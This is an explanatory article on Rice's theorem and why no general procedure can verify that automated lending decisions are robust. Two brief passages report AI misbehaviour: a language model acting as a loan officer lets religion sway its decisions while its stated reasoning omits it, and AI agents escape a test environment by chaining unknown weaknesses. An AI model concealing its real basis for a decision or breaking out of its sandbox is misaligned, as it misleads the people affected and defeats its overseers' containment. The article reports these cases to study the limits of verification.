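# Rice's theorem and the limits of verifying that automated decisions are robust

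## Decision systems, robustness and what a verifier is asked to do

Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem applies to robustness, which some programs have and others don't. A decision is robust if it stays the same when the input changes slightly, and this matters to people when programs make decisions about them, for instance in banking or hiring. A bank that automates its lending would like a procedure that reads the program and reports whether its decisions are robust, and so would the bank's regulator. How much Rice's theorem limits what they can have depends a good deal on what counts as a slight change and on what they expect of the procedure.

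### Robustness at one input and on a set of cases

An automated decision system is a program, hand-written or learned from data, that takes a case as input and returns a decision. The running example is a small lending system. It reads an applicant's yearly income, in whole dollars, and a free-text field where the applicant explains what the loan is for, and it returns *approve* or *refuse*. An application x = (n, t) consists of an income n and a text t, and f(x) is the decision. Neither the income nor the length of the text has an upper limit, so there are infinitely many possible applications.

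The perturbation set U(x) contains the inputs that count as small variations of x. For the income, one simple choice is n − 1, n and n + 1. For the text it might be every version with one character changed, added or removed. The system is robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in U(x),

and it is robust on a set of cases S if it is robust at every x in S. A violation is an input x and a member x′ of U(x) that receive different decisions. The machine-learning literature calls robustness at an input local robustness, and speaks of global robustness when S covers every input that matters.

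People have to choose what belongs in U(x), because the mathematics does not determine it. An article in Communications of the ACM points out that program checking in general requires someone to decide first what counts as a violation, and that this decision is human and subjective. The choice is harder for text than for numbers. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) describes one approach, which measures the distance between two texts using a separate AI model that maps texts of similar meaning to nearby points. Any errors in that model then affect the definition of robustness. U(x) can also include large changes that should not affect the decision, such as a change in the applicant's religion. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat individual fairness, the requirement that similar people receive similar treatment, as a form of robustness.

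Robustness is a particular worry with learned systems because nobody wrote down their decision rules, so nobody can simply read the rules to find cases where a decision depends on something irrelevant. A system with high average accuracy can still have such cases.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) documented a case very close to the lending example. They had Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, act as a loan officer on 2,500 synthetic applications, and compared its decisions on paired versions of each. In one pair, the versions differed only in a single sentence about religious affiliation, and the model refused one and approved the other. Its written reasoning never cited religion. It treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the refused version but as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approved one.

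A single flip is weak evidence, because the researchers collected only one response per version and a language model may answer the same text differently on different runs. The aggregate result is stronger evidence. The model approved minority-religion versions 3.7 percentage points more often, a gap that chance alone would very rarely produce (p ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁷), although the automatic rewriting may have introduced other differences between versions. The definitions above assume that the same input always gets the same decision, so they apply to a model that samples its answers only if one fixes the random seed or counts it as part of the input.

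### Why robustness everywhere is too much to ask

Requiring robustness at every possible input is far too strong for the lending system, because the system would then have to approve everyone or refuse everyone. If the text is fixed and no decision may change between incomes n and n + 1, then f(0) = f(1), f(1) = f(2), and so on, so every income gets the same decision. If no single-character edit may change the decision, the text can't affect it either, because a series of such edits can turn any text into any other.

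Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, proved the corresponding result for classifiers (programs that sort inputs into classes) whose inputs are real numbers. For any distance ε chosen as "small", a classifier that returns at least two different answers fails to be robust somewhere. This is because the class must switch somewhere on the straight line between two inputs in different classes, and there are points arbitrarily close together on either side of the switch. In their simplest example, they trained a classifier on five numbers between 0 and 1, and its answer switches at about 0.6946. The nearest training point, 0.7, is about 0.0054 away. A check of the training points alone would therefore pass the classifier for any ε smaller than that, although robustness fails at the switch for every ε.

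Izza and Marques-Silva conclude from this that efforts to certify robustness are futile. That follows under the definition they take from earlier work, by which a classifier is certifiably robust only if one can obtain a guarantee for *any* input. But it doesn't rule out certifying that the decision about one applicant is robust, because the proof shows only that some input sits at a boundary, and a particular application may not. If the lending system approves all incomes from 30,000 upwards, it is robust at 45,000 but not at 30,000.

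The argument also holds only if small steps connect an approved case to a refused one. Suppose the only perturbations are extra spaces at the end of the text. A system that first strips trailing spaces is robust at every input under that U(x), yet can still approve some applicants and refuse others. The same is true if the perturbations change only the sentence about religion, provided the system deletes that sentence before deciding and uses nothing else that changes with it.

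Small steps do connect any two incomes, so a useful robustness requirement must allow the decision to change at a boundary, for example by specifying which cases it covers. With a threshold at 30,000 and steps of one dollar, robustness fails only at 29,999 and 30,000, and a lender can sensibly require it at every other income. The lender can also specify a finite set of cases, such as "every income from 40,000 to 60,000 with an empty text field", without knowing who will apply. This answers Izza and Marques-Silva's objection to guarantees over a finite set of points, that anyone who knew the inputs in advance would not need machine learning.

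Nobody knows in advance where a learned system's decision boundary runs. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) therefore requires robustness only for inputs that the network classifies with confidence of at least δ, and it uses the smallest δ at which the network passes as a measure of the network's robustness. A higher δ covers fewer inputs, and an applicant whose case the network classifies with confidence just below δ gets no guarantee.

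In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) instead add a third output for inputs too close to a boundary for a guaranteed decision. Two inputs within distance ε of each other must then never receive different ordinary decisions, but the third output counts as agreeing with every output. For example, a lender could refuse applicants with incomes up to $29,999, refer those with exactly $30,000 to a member of staff, and approve those with $30,001 or more. No one-dollar change then turns a refusal into an approval. It can still turn a refusal into a referral, which the applicant may care about a great deal. If a referral counts as a decision in its own right, the system is still not robust to one-dollar changes.

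### Programs as input to other programs

A verifier is a procedure that reads a description of a system and reports whether the system has a given property. Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025), in *Software is Infrastructure*, stress that programs are texts, and that people sometimes have to understand them without running them. Their example is the command `rm -rf ~`, which deletes a user's files, so anyone who runs it to find out what it does loses those files. Similarly, testing a faulty lending system on real applicants could harm them before anyone finds the fault.

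To prove things about all programs at once, mathematicians use the Turing machine, a simple model that Alan Turing described in 1936 and that can compute whatever a program can. It has an unlimited tape of cells, a head that scans one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. Each cell holds a 0, a 1 or a blank. Each rule has the form "in state q, on symbol s, take action a and go to state q′", where the action is to write a symbol or move one cell left or right. The machine stops if it reaches a combination of state and symbol for which it has no rule, but some machines never reach one.

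*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) explains how one machine can take another as input, which verification depends on. A Turing machine's list of rules is finite, so it can be written as a string of 0s and 1s, called the machine's description, and placed on another machine's tape. A universal machine takes a description and an input and simulates the described machine on that input, step by step. Python, C and Java compute the same functions as Turing machines, so "program" can refer to any of them. The description of a hand-written lending system is its source code, while that of a learned system also includes all the numbers that training produced.

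### Sound, complete and always stopping

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a system that lacks the property, and complete if it certifies every system that has it. Ideally, it also always stops with an answer. Any two of these three requirements are easy to meet together. Let the property be robustness at every income from 40,000 to 60,000 when the text field is empty and only the income changes, by at most one dollar.

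A verifier that answers yes for every system always stops and is complete, because it certifies every robust system, but it also certifies every system that isn't robust. One that always answers no also stops every time, and it is sound because it never certifies anything.

A verifier can be both sound and complete if it runs the lending system on every income in the set and every neighbouring income, advancing all the runs together one step at a time. It returns no as soon as two neighbours receive different decisions, and yes once every run has finished and all neighbours agree. A robust system gives a decision on each of these inputs, so all its runs finish and the verifier returns yes. But if the lending program loops forever at an income of 51,200 and there is no violation elsewhere, the verifier runs forever without returning an answer. The correct answer is no, because a system that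 returns no decision at an income is not robust there. With a time limit the verifier would always stop, but it would no longer be complete, because it would reject some robust programs that are slow.

Papers differ on whether completeness requires a verifier to stop. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) treats stopping as a separate requirement, whereas *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls a verifier complete only if it produces a proof or a counterexample in finite time. Soundness concerns the description that the verifier reads. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) misleads verifiers that are sound in theory by exploiting the gap between a full-precision network and the version that runs, which may round numbers differently.

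### The halting problem

To avoid waiting forever, the verifier would need a test that detects when a run will never finish. Turing's work showed that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops.

Suppose a program H could read the description of any program p and any input x, always stop, and correctly return *halts* or *runs forever* for p on x. We could then use H to build another program, D. Given a description p, D runs H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own description. If H returns *halts*, D enters an endless loop; if H returns *runs forever*, D stops. Since D is a program, it has a description d. If D halts on d, then H returned *halts*, which sent D into its endless loop, so D does not halt. If D runs forever on d, then H returned *runs forever*, which made D stop. Both cases are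 contradictory, so H cannot exist.

The proof shows that no single test works for every program. Tests can still recognise many loops, and trivial loops are easy to spot, but Bédard observes that any fixed algorithm will miss some of the more convoluted ways a program can loop.

A question is decidable if some algorithm always stops and returns the right yes or no. It is confirmable (also called semi-decidable or recognisable), which is a weaker property, if some algorithm eventually returns yes in every true case and never in a false one, though it may run forever on the false ones. Halting is confirmable but not decidable. We can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. Waiting can never confirm that a program runs forever, and no other method can confirm this for every program that does. If such a method existed, we could run it alongside the program, and whichever finished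 first would tell us whether the program halts, so halting would be decidable.

A verifier that runs the system and waits for its decisions can confirm robustness on a finite set of cases, as long as each perturbation set is also finite. When there are infinitely many possible applications, running the system can confirm a violation but not robustness. The verifier can work through the applications and their neighbours, giving each run more and more time, and it will eventually find a violation if one exists. If none exists, the search goes on forever and never returns yes, because there are always unchecked applications that might contain a violation.

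## Rice's theorem and its proof for robustness

Rice proved the theorem in his 1951 doctoral thesis at Syracuse University, written under Paul Rosenbloom, and published it in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953). The paper is about sets of whole numbers that a program can list. Suppose some of these sets have a property P and others don't. Rice showed that no general method can take a program that lists a set and decide whether the set has P.

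Robustness needs a version of the theorem about the whole function that a program computes, meaning which output it returns for each input. A lending program that approves some applicants and refuses others returns the same two values, *approve* and *refuse*, whichever applicants it approves, so the set of values doesn't show whether neighbouring applications get the same decision. Modern statements of the theorem take this whole-function form, in which every non-trivial extensional property of programs is undecidable. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) extends the theorem to other models of computation, including one kind of neural network.

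### Extensional and non-trivial properties

A property is extensional if programs that compute the same function either all have it or all lack it. "Approves an applicant with an income of $45,000 and an empty text field" is extensional. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, by Hemaspaandra and Rothe, gives a non-extensional example, which is running for at least seven steps on the input 1776. If a program stops after three steps on that input, adding seven idle steps at the start gives it the property without changing the function it computes. This property is also decidable, because a verifier can run the program for up to seven steps and see whether it stops earlier.

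Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties that aren't extensional, but some of these properties are undecidable anyway. For example, whether a program ever reaches a particular line of its code isn't extensional, because another program can compute the same function without that line. It is still undecidable, because the program might reach the line only after it finishes simulating another machine, which may never halt.

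Which properties are extensional also depends on what we take a program to compute. Hemaspaandra and Rothe state the theorem for the set of inputs that a program accepts. Their version doesn't directly cover whether a program runs forever on some input, because a program that doesn't accept an input may either reject it or never stop. In lending, refusing an application is different from never reaching a decision, so here two programs compute the same function only if they return the same decisions and run forever on the same applications.

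A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. Approving the applicant with $45,000 is a non-trivial property. "Solves the halting problem" is a trivial property because no program has it, so a verifier that always answers no is correct.

To check both conditions for robustness, let S be all applications with an empty text field and an income of at least $40,000, and let U(x) contain x and the applications with an income one dollar higher or lower. Since one-dollar steps connect all these incomes, a system is robust on S if it returns the same decision for every income from $39,999 upwards. This condition depends only on the system's decisions, so robustness on S is extensional. Two neural networks that compute the same function are either both robust or both not robust, even if their parameters differ.

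It is also non-trivial. Let G be a program that approves incomes of $30,000 or more and refuses lower ones, and let B be a program that does the same with a threshold of $50,000. G is robust on S, but B is not, because it refuses $49,999 and approves $50,000.

### The proof

The proof shows that a verifier of robustness could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose V is a procedure that reads the description of any lending program, always stops, and correctly returns *robust* or *not robust*. For now, suppose also that a program counts as robust whenever it has no violation on S, even if it runs forever on some or all applications.

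Take any machine M and any input w. We can then write a lending program T that handles an application x in two steps:

1. Simulate M on w, ignoring x.
2. If the simulation stops, run B on x and return B's decision.

If M halts on w, the first step always finishes, so T makes the same decisions as B. T therefore has B's violation at $49,999 and $50,000 and is not robust. If M runs forever on w, T never finishes the first step and returns no decision on any application, so it has no violation and is robust. T is therefore robust exactly when M runs forever on w.

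We can now test whether M halts on w by writing T and running V on its description. If V returns *robust*, M runs forever on w, and if V returns *not robust*, M halts. The test always stops, because writing T only requires inserting the descriptions of M and w into a fixed template, and V always stops by assumption. The test never runs T, so it doesn't matter that T might run forever. But no algorithm can solve the halting problem, so V cannot exist.

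Logicians call this kind of translation a many-one reduction. It is a computable rule that turns every instance of one question into an instance of another with the same answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* explains that if the first question is undecidable, so is the second. Likewise, if the first is not confirmable, neither is the second.

Bédard proves the general theorem with the same construction. A program that runs forever on every input either has the property or lacks it, and a program of the opposite kind takes the role of B. If no example is known, running the supposed verifier on all programs in turn will find one, which must exist because the property is non-trivial. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) instead requires two explicit programs, one with the property and one without, such as G and B for robustness.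 Its proof works whether or not the program that runs forever has the property.

Another proof uses Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets us write a program that obtains its own description and computes with it. Given a supposed verifier V, we write a program C that runs V on C's description. C then behaves like B if V returns *robust* and like G if V returns *not robust*, so V is wrong about C in both cases.

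For any procedure proposed as a perfect verifier, this proof constructs a specific program that the procedure gets wrong. The developers could add C to a list of exceptions, but the result would be a new verifier, and the same construction would produce another program that it gets wrong. C returns a decision on every application, because V, G and B all stop, so the argument doesn't depend on how we treat missing decisions.

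### Two definitions and two levels of difficulty

The original requirement, f(x′) = f(x), is the strict definition of robustness, and it holds only if both decisions exist. The lenient definition only rules out violations, so a program that never returns a decision satisfies it, though a lender would hardly call such a program robust.

Under the strict definition, the program T built from B is never robust, because it has a violation if M halts and returns no decisions if M runs forever. Checking whether T is robust therefore can't determine whether M halts. The proof works if we replace B with the robust program G. The new program makes the same decisions as G if M halts and returns nothing if M runs forever. It is therefore strictly robust exactly when M halts, so a verifier of strict robustness would solve the halting problem.

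So both definitions make robustness undecidable, but they differ in what an algorithm can confirm. Written out in full, lenient robustness on S is the condition that

for every x in S, every x′ in U(x) and every number of steps t, the runs on x and x′ do not both finish within t steps with different decisions.

For any particular x, x′ and t, an algorithm can check the last part by running the program for t steps on each application. Failures of lenient robustness are therefore confirmable by the search for violations described earlier. Lenient robustness itself isn't confirmable. If a procedure could confirm it, applying that procedure to the program T built from B would confirm that M runs forever, which no method can do for every machine.

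Strict robustness has a different form:

for every x in S and every x′ in U(x), there is a number of steps t within which the runs on x and x′ both finish with the same decision.

Neither strict robustness nor its failure is confirmable. The program built from G fails to be strictly robust exactly when M runs forever on w, so confirming its failure would confirm that M runs forever. For robustness, we use a program Q that simulates M on w for n steps when an applicant's income is n dollars. If M hasn't stopped by then, Q approves the application, and if M has stopped, Q enters an endless loop. If M runs forever on w, Q approves every income and is strictly robust. If M halts after k steps, Q returns no decision for any income of k dollars or more, so it isn't strictly robust. Confirming that Q is strictly robust would therefore confirm that M runs forever.

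The arithmetical hierarchy, which Stephen Kleene and Andrzej Mostowski introduced independently in the 1940s, classifies questions by how often "for every" and "there is" alternate in front of a condition that an algorithm can check. The confirmable questions are those with a single block of "there is". Lenient robustness has a single block of "for every", which puts it on the first level, written Π₁. Strict robustness on an infinite set has "for every" followed by "there is", which puts it on the second level, Π₂.

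Running the program is enough to confirm strict robustness on a finite set of cases. The form is then just "there is", because a single number of steps t can cover all the runs. The table assumes that each perturbation set is finite.

| Definition | Set of cases | Form | Is robustness confirmable? | Is failure confirmable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Finite or infinite | For every | No | Yes |
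| Strict | Finite | There is | Yes | No |
| Strict | Infinite | For every, there is | No | No |

The second level is harder because even a device that always answered the halting problem correctly would not let us decide strict robustness on S. It would let us decide lenient robustness with one question, whether the search for a violation ever stops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a problem that such a device would leave unsolved, which is deciding whether a program p halts on every whole number. We can turn this into a question about lending by writing a program that, for an income of 39,999 + k dollars, runs p on k and then approves the application. This program is strictly robust on S exactly when p halts on every whole number.

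Rice's proof helps explain these differences. Rice showed that if a property of sets is confirmable and some finite set has it, every set that includes that finite set has it too. He also showed that no confirmable property belongs only to infinite sets. The same reasoning applies to a lending program if we treat the program as the set of its decisions, each paired with its application. A violation remains a violation however many other decisions the program makes, and violations are confirmable. Lenient robustness can disappear when a program makes more decisions, and strict robustness on S requires infinitely many decisions, so neither is confirmable. Strict failure isn't confirmable either, because the program might still make the missing decisions.

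His main theorem follows quickly from these two results. Together they imply that any confirmable property that at least one set has must also belong to the set of all whole numbers, because that set includes every finite set. If a property were decidable, both it and its opposite would be confirmable. If each also belonged to at least one set, the set of all whole numbers would have both, which is impossible.

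Rice conjectured that a verifier that reads a program's code can confirm no more properties of these sets than one that only watches the program run. He proposed that every confirmable property has a list of finite sets, and that a set has the property exactly when it includes one on the list. A verifier can therefore confirm the property by running the program and waiting for one of the listed sets to appear. Later work proved the conjecture, which textbooks now call the Rice–Shapiro theorem.

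### What the theorem denies and what it permits

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that always stops and is right about every program. Hemaspaandra and Rothe call programs "completely nontransparent", but they limit this claim to the general case. Rice made the same reservation: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." For example, anyone can see that G is robust on S by reading its one threshold.

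Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a single program taken alone. For any one program, either a procedure that always returns *robust* or one that always returns *not robust* gives the right answer. This doesn't help a lender who doesn't know which procedure is right, but it means that undecidability applies to the whole collection of programs, not to any individual program.

A limit on what can be proved comes closer to affecting individual programs. Bédard shows that for every formal theory that has fixed axioms and rules, has an algorithm for checking proofs, and proves no falsehoods, some program runs forever but the theory cannot prove that it does. The same holds for lenient robustness. If such a theory could prove each robust program robust, we could decide robustness by searching for a proof and a violation side by side, because one search would always succeed. But robustness is undecidable,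 so whatever theory a verifier uses, there is a robust program that the theory cannot prove robust. A stronger theory may prove that program robust, but it will fail to do so for others.

A verifier can avoid all errors if it may abstain, returning neither "certified" nor "violation found", but it must then abstain on infinitely many programs. If it abstained on only finitely many, we could add a list of the correct answers for them and get the verifier that the theorem rules out. For the same reason, a verifier that always stops and never abstains must be wrong about infinitely many programs. The theorem doesn't show whether those programs resemble any that a bank would use. A verifier could therefore abstain on infinitely many programs and still answer correctly for every lending program that anyone submits.

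A verifier can also answer yes or no every time if it errs only in one direction. Abstract interpretation, a standard method of program analysis, does this by tracking an approximation of the values a program might handle. For G, the analysis could start from the range "$39,999 or more". Every income in this range passes the test "at least $30,000", so the analysis finds that G always approves and certifies it. If G also subtracted the income from itself and refused the application when the result was above zero, its decisions would stay the same, because the result is always zero. But an analysis that tracks only ranges treats the two incomes as if they could differ, so it can't rule out a refusal and rejects a robust program.

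It would be useful to know in advance which programs an analysis like this can handle without losing anything that matters. *Elusive but Coverable* (2026) studies where the classes of such programs lie in the arithmetical hierarchy, for a fixed analysis and a given range of inputs. It also describes how to generate a representative family of programs whose behaviour covers the whole class.

Testing errs in the other direction. Suppose a bank runs a program on every income up to a million dollars, with a time limit on each run, and rejects the program only if it finds a violation. The bank never rejects a robust program, but it accepts a non-robust one whose decision first changes at two million dollars.

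The remaining option is to restrict the programs. A bank could require every lending program to be a finite list of income thresholds with a decision for each band between them. A verifier can read the list and check whether the decision changes anywhere above $39,999. This verifier is sound and complete, and it always stops. The bank gives up any system it can't write in this form, including one that reads the free-text field.

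Restricting the programs does not always make their properties decidable. Rice showed that his theorem about sets still holds for the primitive recursive functions alone, which programs can compute using only loops whose limits are fixed before they start. Such programs always stop, yet properties of the sets they list remain undecidable. A restriction can also make a question decidable but still take a lot of computation to answer. Hemaspaandra and Rothe study Boolean circuits, which have a fixed number of input bits, so one can always try every input. They prove that a fast algorithm for deciding any non-trivial property of the number of inputs on which a circuit outputs 1 would give fast algorithms for a whole class of problems that have no known fast algorithm.

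The bank could require its developers to submit a proof of robustness with each program instead of restricting what the program may compute. The developers then have to find the proof, and the verifier only has to check it, which an algorithm can always do. Some robust programs will fail this requirement because their developers can't find a proof, and the bank has to do without them or accept them on weaker evidence.

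## When the system always answers and only one decision is in question

The proof of Rice's theorem relies on lending programs that may simulate a machine forever and never reach a decision. No bank would use such a program, because banks need a decision on every application. But even among programs that always reach a decision, no verifier can handle them all, because a program can contain the same simulation and still answer every time.

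### Programs that always answer

For any machine M and input w, we can write a program that approves an income of n dollars unless M, started on w, halts within n steps. For an income of $45,000, the program simulates up to 45,000 steps, checks whether M has halted, and answers. If M runs forever, the program approves every income. If M halts after k steps, where we can assume k is at least 1, the program approves incomes below k dollars and refuses all others, so the incomes k − 1 and k form a violation of robustness. The program is therefore robust at every income exactly when M never halts, and a verifier that could decide robustness at every income for all programs that always answer would solve the halting problem.

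A lender who wants robustness only for incomes of $40,000 and above has the same problem. The program can apply a fixed threshold of $30,000 to incomes up to $39,999. Above that, it can simulate M for k steps when the income is 39,999 + k dollars.

Verification is somewhat easier when the system always answers. No decision is ever missing, so the strict and lenient definitions of robustness agree. Strict robustness on an infinite set of cases therefore drops from the second level of the arithmetical hierarchy to the first, where failures can be confirmed but robustness can't.

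Time limits help only if they don't depend on the length of the application. Suppose the bank allows each program a running time proportional to that length. A program can then simulate M for as many steps as the text field has characters, refuse if M has stopped, and stay within the limit. But if the bank allows a million steps for any application, the program can never read past the first million characters. Only finitely many different inputs can then affect its decision, and a verifier could in principle try them all.

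The verifier's task is also easier because it no longer matters what it does with programs that sometimes fail to answer. This affects the proof from Kleene's recursion theorem, in which a program C runs the supposed verifier V on C's own description and then does the opposite of what V predicts. If V never returns a result for C, then C never answers either, so V hasn't failed on an always-answering program.

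We can repair the proof by limiting how long V runs. Given an income of n dollars, a new program C′ runs V on the description of C′ for n steps. It refuses if V has returned *robust* and approves otherwise, so C′ always answers. If V returns *robust* after k steps, C′ starts refusing at k dollars and isn't robust. If V returns *not robust*, or never returns anything, C′ approves every income and is robust. V therefore either gives the wrong answer about C′ or never answers. If V is sound, it never certifies C′, although C′ is robust.

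### What reading a program adds to running it

These constructions are instances of a general limit on what a verifier can learn from a program's description. For programs that may run forever, that limit is the Rice–Shapiro theorem. If such a program has a property that a verifier can confirm, then finitely many of the program's decisions are enough to guarantee that property.

The corresponding result for always-answering programs is the Kreisel–Lacombe–Shoenfield–Tseitin theorem. According to *Computable analysis on the space of marked groups* (2021), Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield proved it in 1957, and Tseitin obtained it independently in 1962 in a more general setting. Suppose an algorithm correctly decides an extensional property for every always-answering program. Then each such program has a finite set of inputs such that every other always-answering program that makes the same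 decisions on those inputs gets the same answer from the algorithm. Hoyrup and Rojas (2014), in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*, explain that an algorithm trying to decide a property from a program can do no better than run the program.

Robustness on an infinite set of incomes is undecidable for always-answering programs, because no finite set of decisions can confirm it. For example, the program G, with its single threshold at $30,000, is robust from $40,000 upwards. But for any finite list of incomes, another program can agree with G on the whole list and still not be robust, because it refuses a single income above $40,000 that isn't on the list.

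The theorem applies to deciding a property, but not to confirming one. Hoyrup and Rojas cite a 1958 result by Richard Friedberg that some properties of always-answering programs can be confirmed by reading the program but not by running it. Even reading the program isn't enough to confirm robustness in every true case, because a procedure that did so would also confirm that M runs forever.

The theorem also assumes that the verifier must handle every program that always answers. A bank might accept only programs written in a restricted language, such as one in which every loop has a fixed limit. Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, characterised what is decidable in such languages and found that a verifier can decide some properties that no finite set of decisions is enough to settle.

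A simple case of his construction numbers all the programs in the language 0, 1, 2 and so on. A program has the property if, for every n, its first n decisions match those of at least one program numbered n or lower. Program 500 passes for every n from 500 upwards because it matches itself, so a verifier only has to check the values of n below 500, which takes finitely many runs. But someone who could only watch the decisions, without knowing the program's number, could never be sure that the property holds, because a later decision might break it.

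This verifier uses the description only to get an upper limit on the program's number. Hoyrup and Rojas proved that, over a wide range of settings, the only useful information a description adds is a limit on the size of the shortest program that computes the same thing. For robustness, this limit is useless in practice. Only finitely many always-answering programs have a given length, so some income is high enough that every non-robust one among them has a violation at or below it. But no algorithm can compute such an income from the length, because a verifier could then decide robustness by checking every income up to it. Restricting the language to programs with bounded loops doesn't change this, since the program that simulates M for n steps needs only one loop with a limit of n.

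### A single application

An applicant cares mainly about the decision on their own application. Let x be an application with an income of $45,000 and the text "car repair", and let U(x) contain x and every version of it with more text added at the end. Consider a program that approves applications with this income unless M halts within n steps, where n is the number of added characters. The program approves x, which has no added characters. If M halts after k steps, the program refuses versions with k added characters, so it isn't robust at x. If M never halts, the program approves every version, so it is robust at x. Robustness at x is therefore undecidable, even though x is fixed and the program answers quickly.

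The same difficulty arises with numbers if the perturbation set is infinite, which it can be even when every perturbation is small. Suppose a lender's program reads a debt-to-income ratio as an exact fraction, and U(x) contains every fraction within 0.01 of x = 2/5. The program approves 2/5. For any other fraction, written in lowest terms with denominator q, it simulates M for q steps and refuses if M has halted. There are fractions with arbitrarily large denominators within 0.01 of 2/5, so if M ever halts, the program refuses one of them. The program is therefore robust at 2/5 exactly when M runs forever.

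If U(x) is a finite list, robustness at x is decidable for every program that always answers. The verifier runs the program on each member of the list and compares the decisions. The longer the list, the less practical this is. Changing the income by at most one dollar gives a list of three applications. A 100-character text has about 19,000 versions with at most one character changed, added or removed, using the 95 printable characters of a standard keyboard. A computer can easily check that many.

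But if an applicant may append up to 20 characters, the number of versions is

95⁰ + 95¹ + … + 95²⁰ ≈ 3.6 × 10³⁹.

At a billion runs per second, checking them all would take around 10²³ years. The number of cases is even larger for images. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels. If each one may stay the same or become one grey level lighter or darker, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ versions, or about 10³⁷⁴, provided no pixel is already completely black or white. A person would struggle to see any difference between them. A guarantee for sets this large has to come from a method that avoids trying every case.

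The verifier also needs to know when it has reached the end of the list. Suppose U(x) contains x and, if M halts, the version of x with exactly as many added characters as M takes steps. This set never has more than two members, and a verifier can check whether any application belongs to it by running M for the right number of steps. But the verifier can't decide whether a program that refuses every application with added text is robust at x. The program is trivial to understand, so the difficulty comes entirely from the perturbation set. A lender who defines small changes by a rule should therefore make sure that the rule gives a list that someone can complete.

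### Finding a violation and excluding one

A violation consists of two applications. Anyone who can run the program can submit both and see that the decisions differ, without trusting whoever found the pair or knowing how they found it. For instance, an applicant could show a regulator that adding a sentence about religion turns an approval into a refusal. The pair is a finite witness, meaning evidence that an algorithm can check in finite time.

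In general, there is no such witness for the absence of violations. If every robust program had a witness that an algorithm could check, robustness would be confirmable, because a verifier could try possible witnesses until it found one that fitted.

Kang and Kim's *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) applies this asymmetry to AI agents that search for ways to break into software. Such an agent combines a statistical part, which proposes candidate attacks, with a check that runs each one to see if it works. Even if the statistical part were trained on every attack ever written, it could not establish in general that a program has no weaknesses.

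Kang and Kim prove that it can't. They assume that the proposer is an algorithm and that it may try only a limited number of candidates, with the limit computed by an algorithm from the program under attack. Any attack the search finds proves that the program is unsafe. But if the underlying question is undecidable, there are infinitely many unsafe programs for which the search wrongly reports that there is no attack. If there were only finitely many such errors, a list of exceptions could correct them, and the question would be decidable.

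For a lender, the candidates are pairs of applications. A better search is worth using because it will find more violations in the time available, but no improvement can make a failure to find one conclusive for all programs. Kang and Kim note that the search's negative answers are correct wherever an algorithm can compute how many candidates are enough to check. An algorithm can do this when the perturbation set is a finite list, although there may be far too many candidates to try.

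Their paper's main example is the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. Agents built on an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment by chaining several previously unknown weaknesses, although OpenAI had tested and validated the environment. The breach illustrates well how little a finite list of passed tests can rule out. But it isn't evidence that undecidability caused the failure, because tests also miss things in finite systems that are too large to check completely.

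Kang and Kim count a claim as "assured" only if a formal proof of it is available. This definition suits their theorem, but it leaves out evidence that falls short of proof. If a thorough search has found no violation near an application, the lender has some reason to expect that there is none. The strength of that reason depends on how the search chose its candidates, and reporting the result as a guarantee would be a mistake. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) makes the same point about learned systems built from decision trees, where a failed attack doesn't imply that no successful one exists.

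Witnesses also aren't enough to prove that a system is fragile everywhere. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers an evaluation that finds a successful attack on every input in a sample. Each attack proves that the network isn't robust at that input, but together they don't prove that it is fragile at every input in its intended domain. That claim has the form "for every x there is a perturbation that changes the decision". It is decidable for finite networks, but the paper places it one level higher in a hierarchy of computational difficulty than robustness at a single input. So attacks on a sample don't prove a developer's claim that a backup system is needed in every case.

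### Learning a robust rule

A bank that learns its lending rule from past cases may need only a training method that produces robust rules, not a verifier for arbitrary programs. Learning theory has its own versions of the undecidability results, and they don't always match what one would expect from the verification results.

For a case x with correct decision y, a rule's robust loss is 1 if the rule gives any member of U(x) a decision other than y, and 0 otherwise. A training method that tries to minimise this loss seems to need a way to compute it.

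Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, observed that this is a problem when inputs are rational numbers. In their preferred definition, the loss at x is 1 if, for some input near x, the rule's decision differs from the correct decision for that input, which may not be the correct decision for x. They remark that this loss is "recursively enumerable, but not recursive", which in the terms used here means that a loss of 1 is confirmable but not decidable.

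The paper doesn't prove this, but the program that reads debt-to-income ratios can be used to prove it. Suppose the correct decision is always to approve. The program's loss at 2/5 is then 1 exactly when M halts. Searching through the nearby fractions will eventually confirm a loss of 1, but no algorithm can always detect a loss of 0. If there are only finitely many inputs, such as bit strings of a fixed length, the loss is computable as long as the learner can ask for the correct decision on any input. The paper adds that assumptions about the rule, such as a limit on how quickly its output can change, may also make the loss computable in particular cases.

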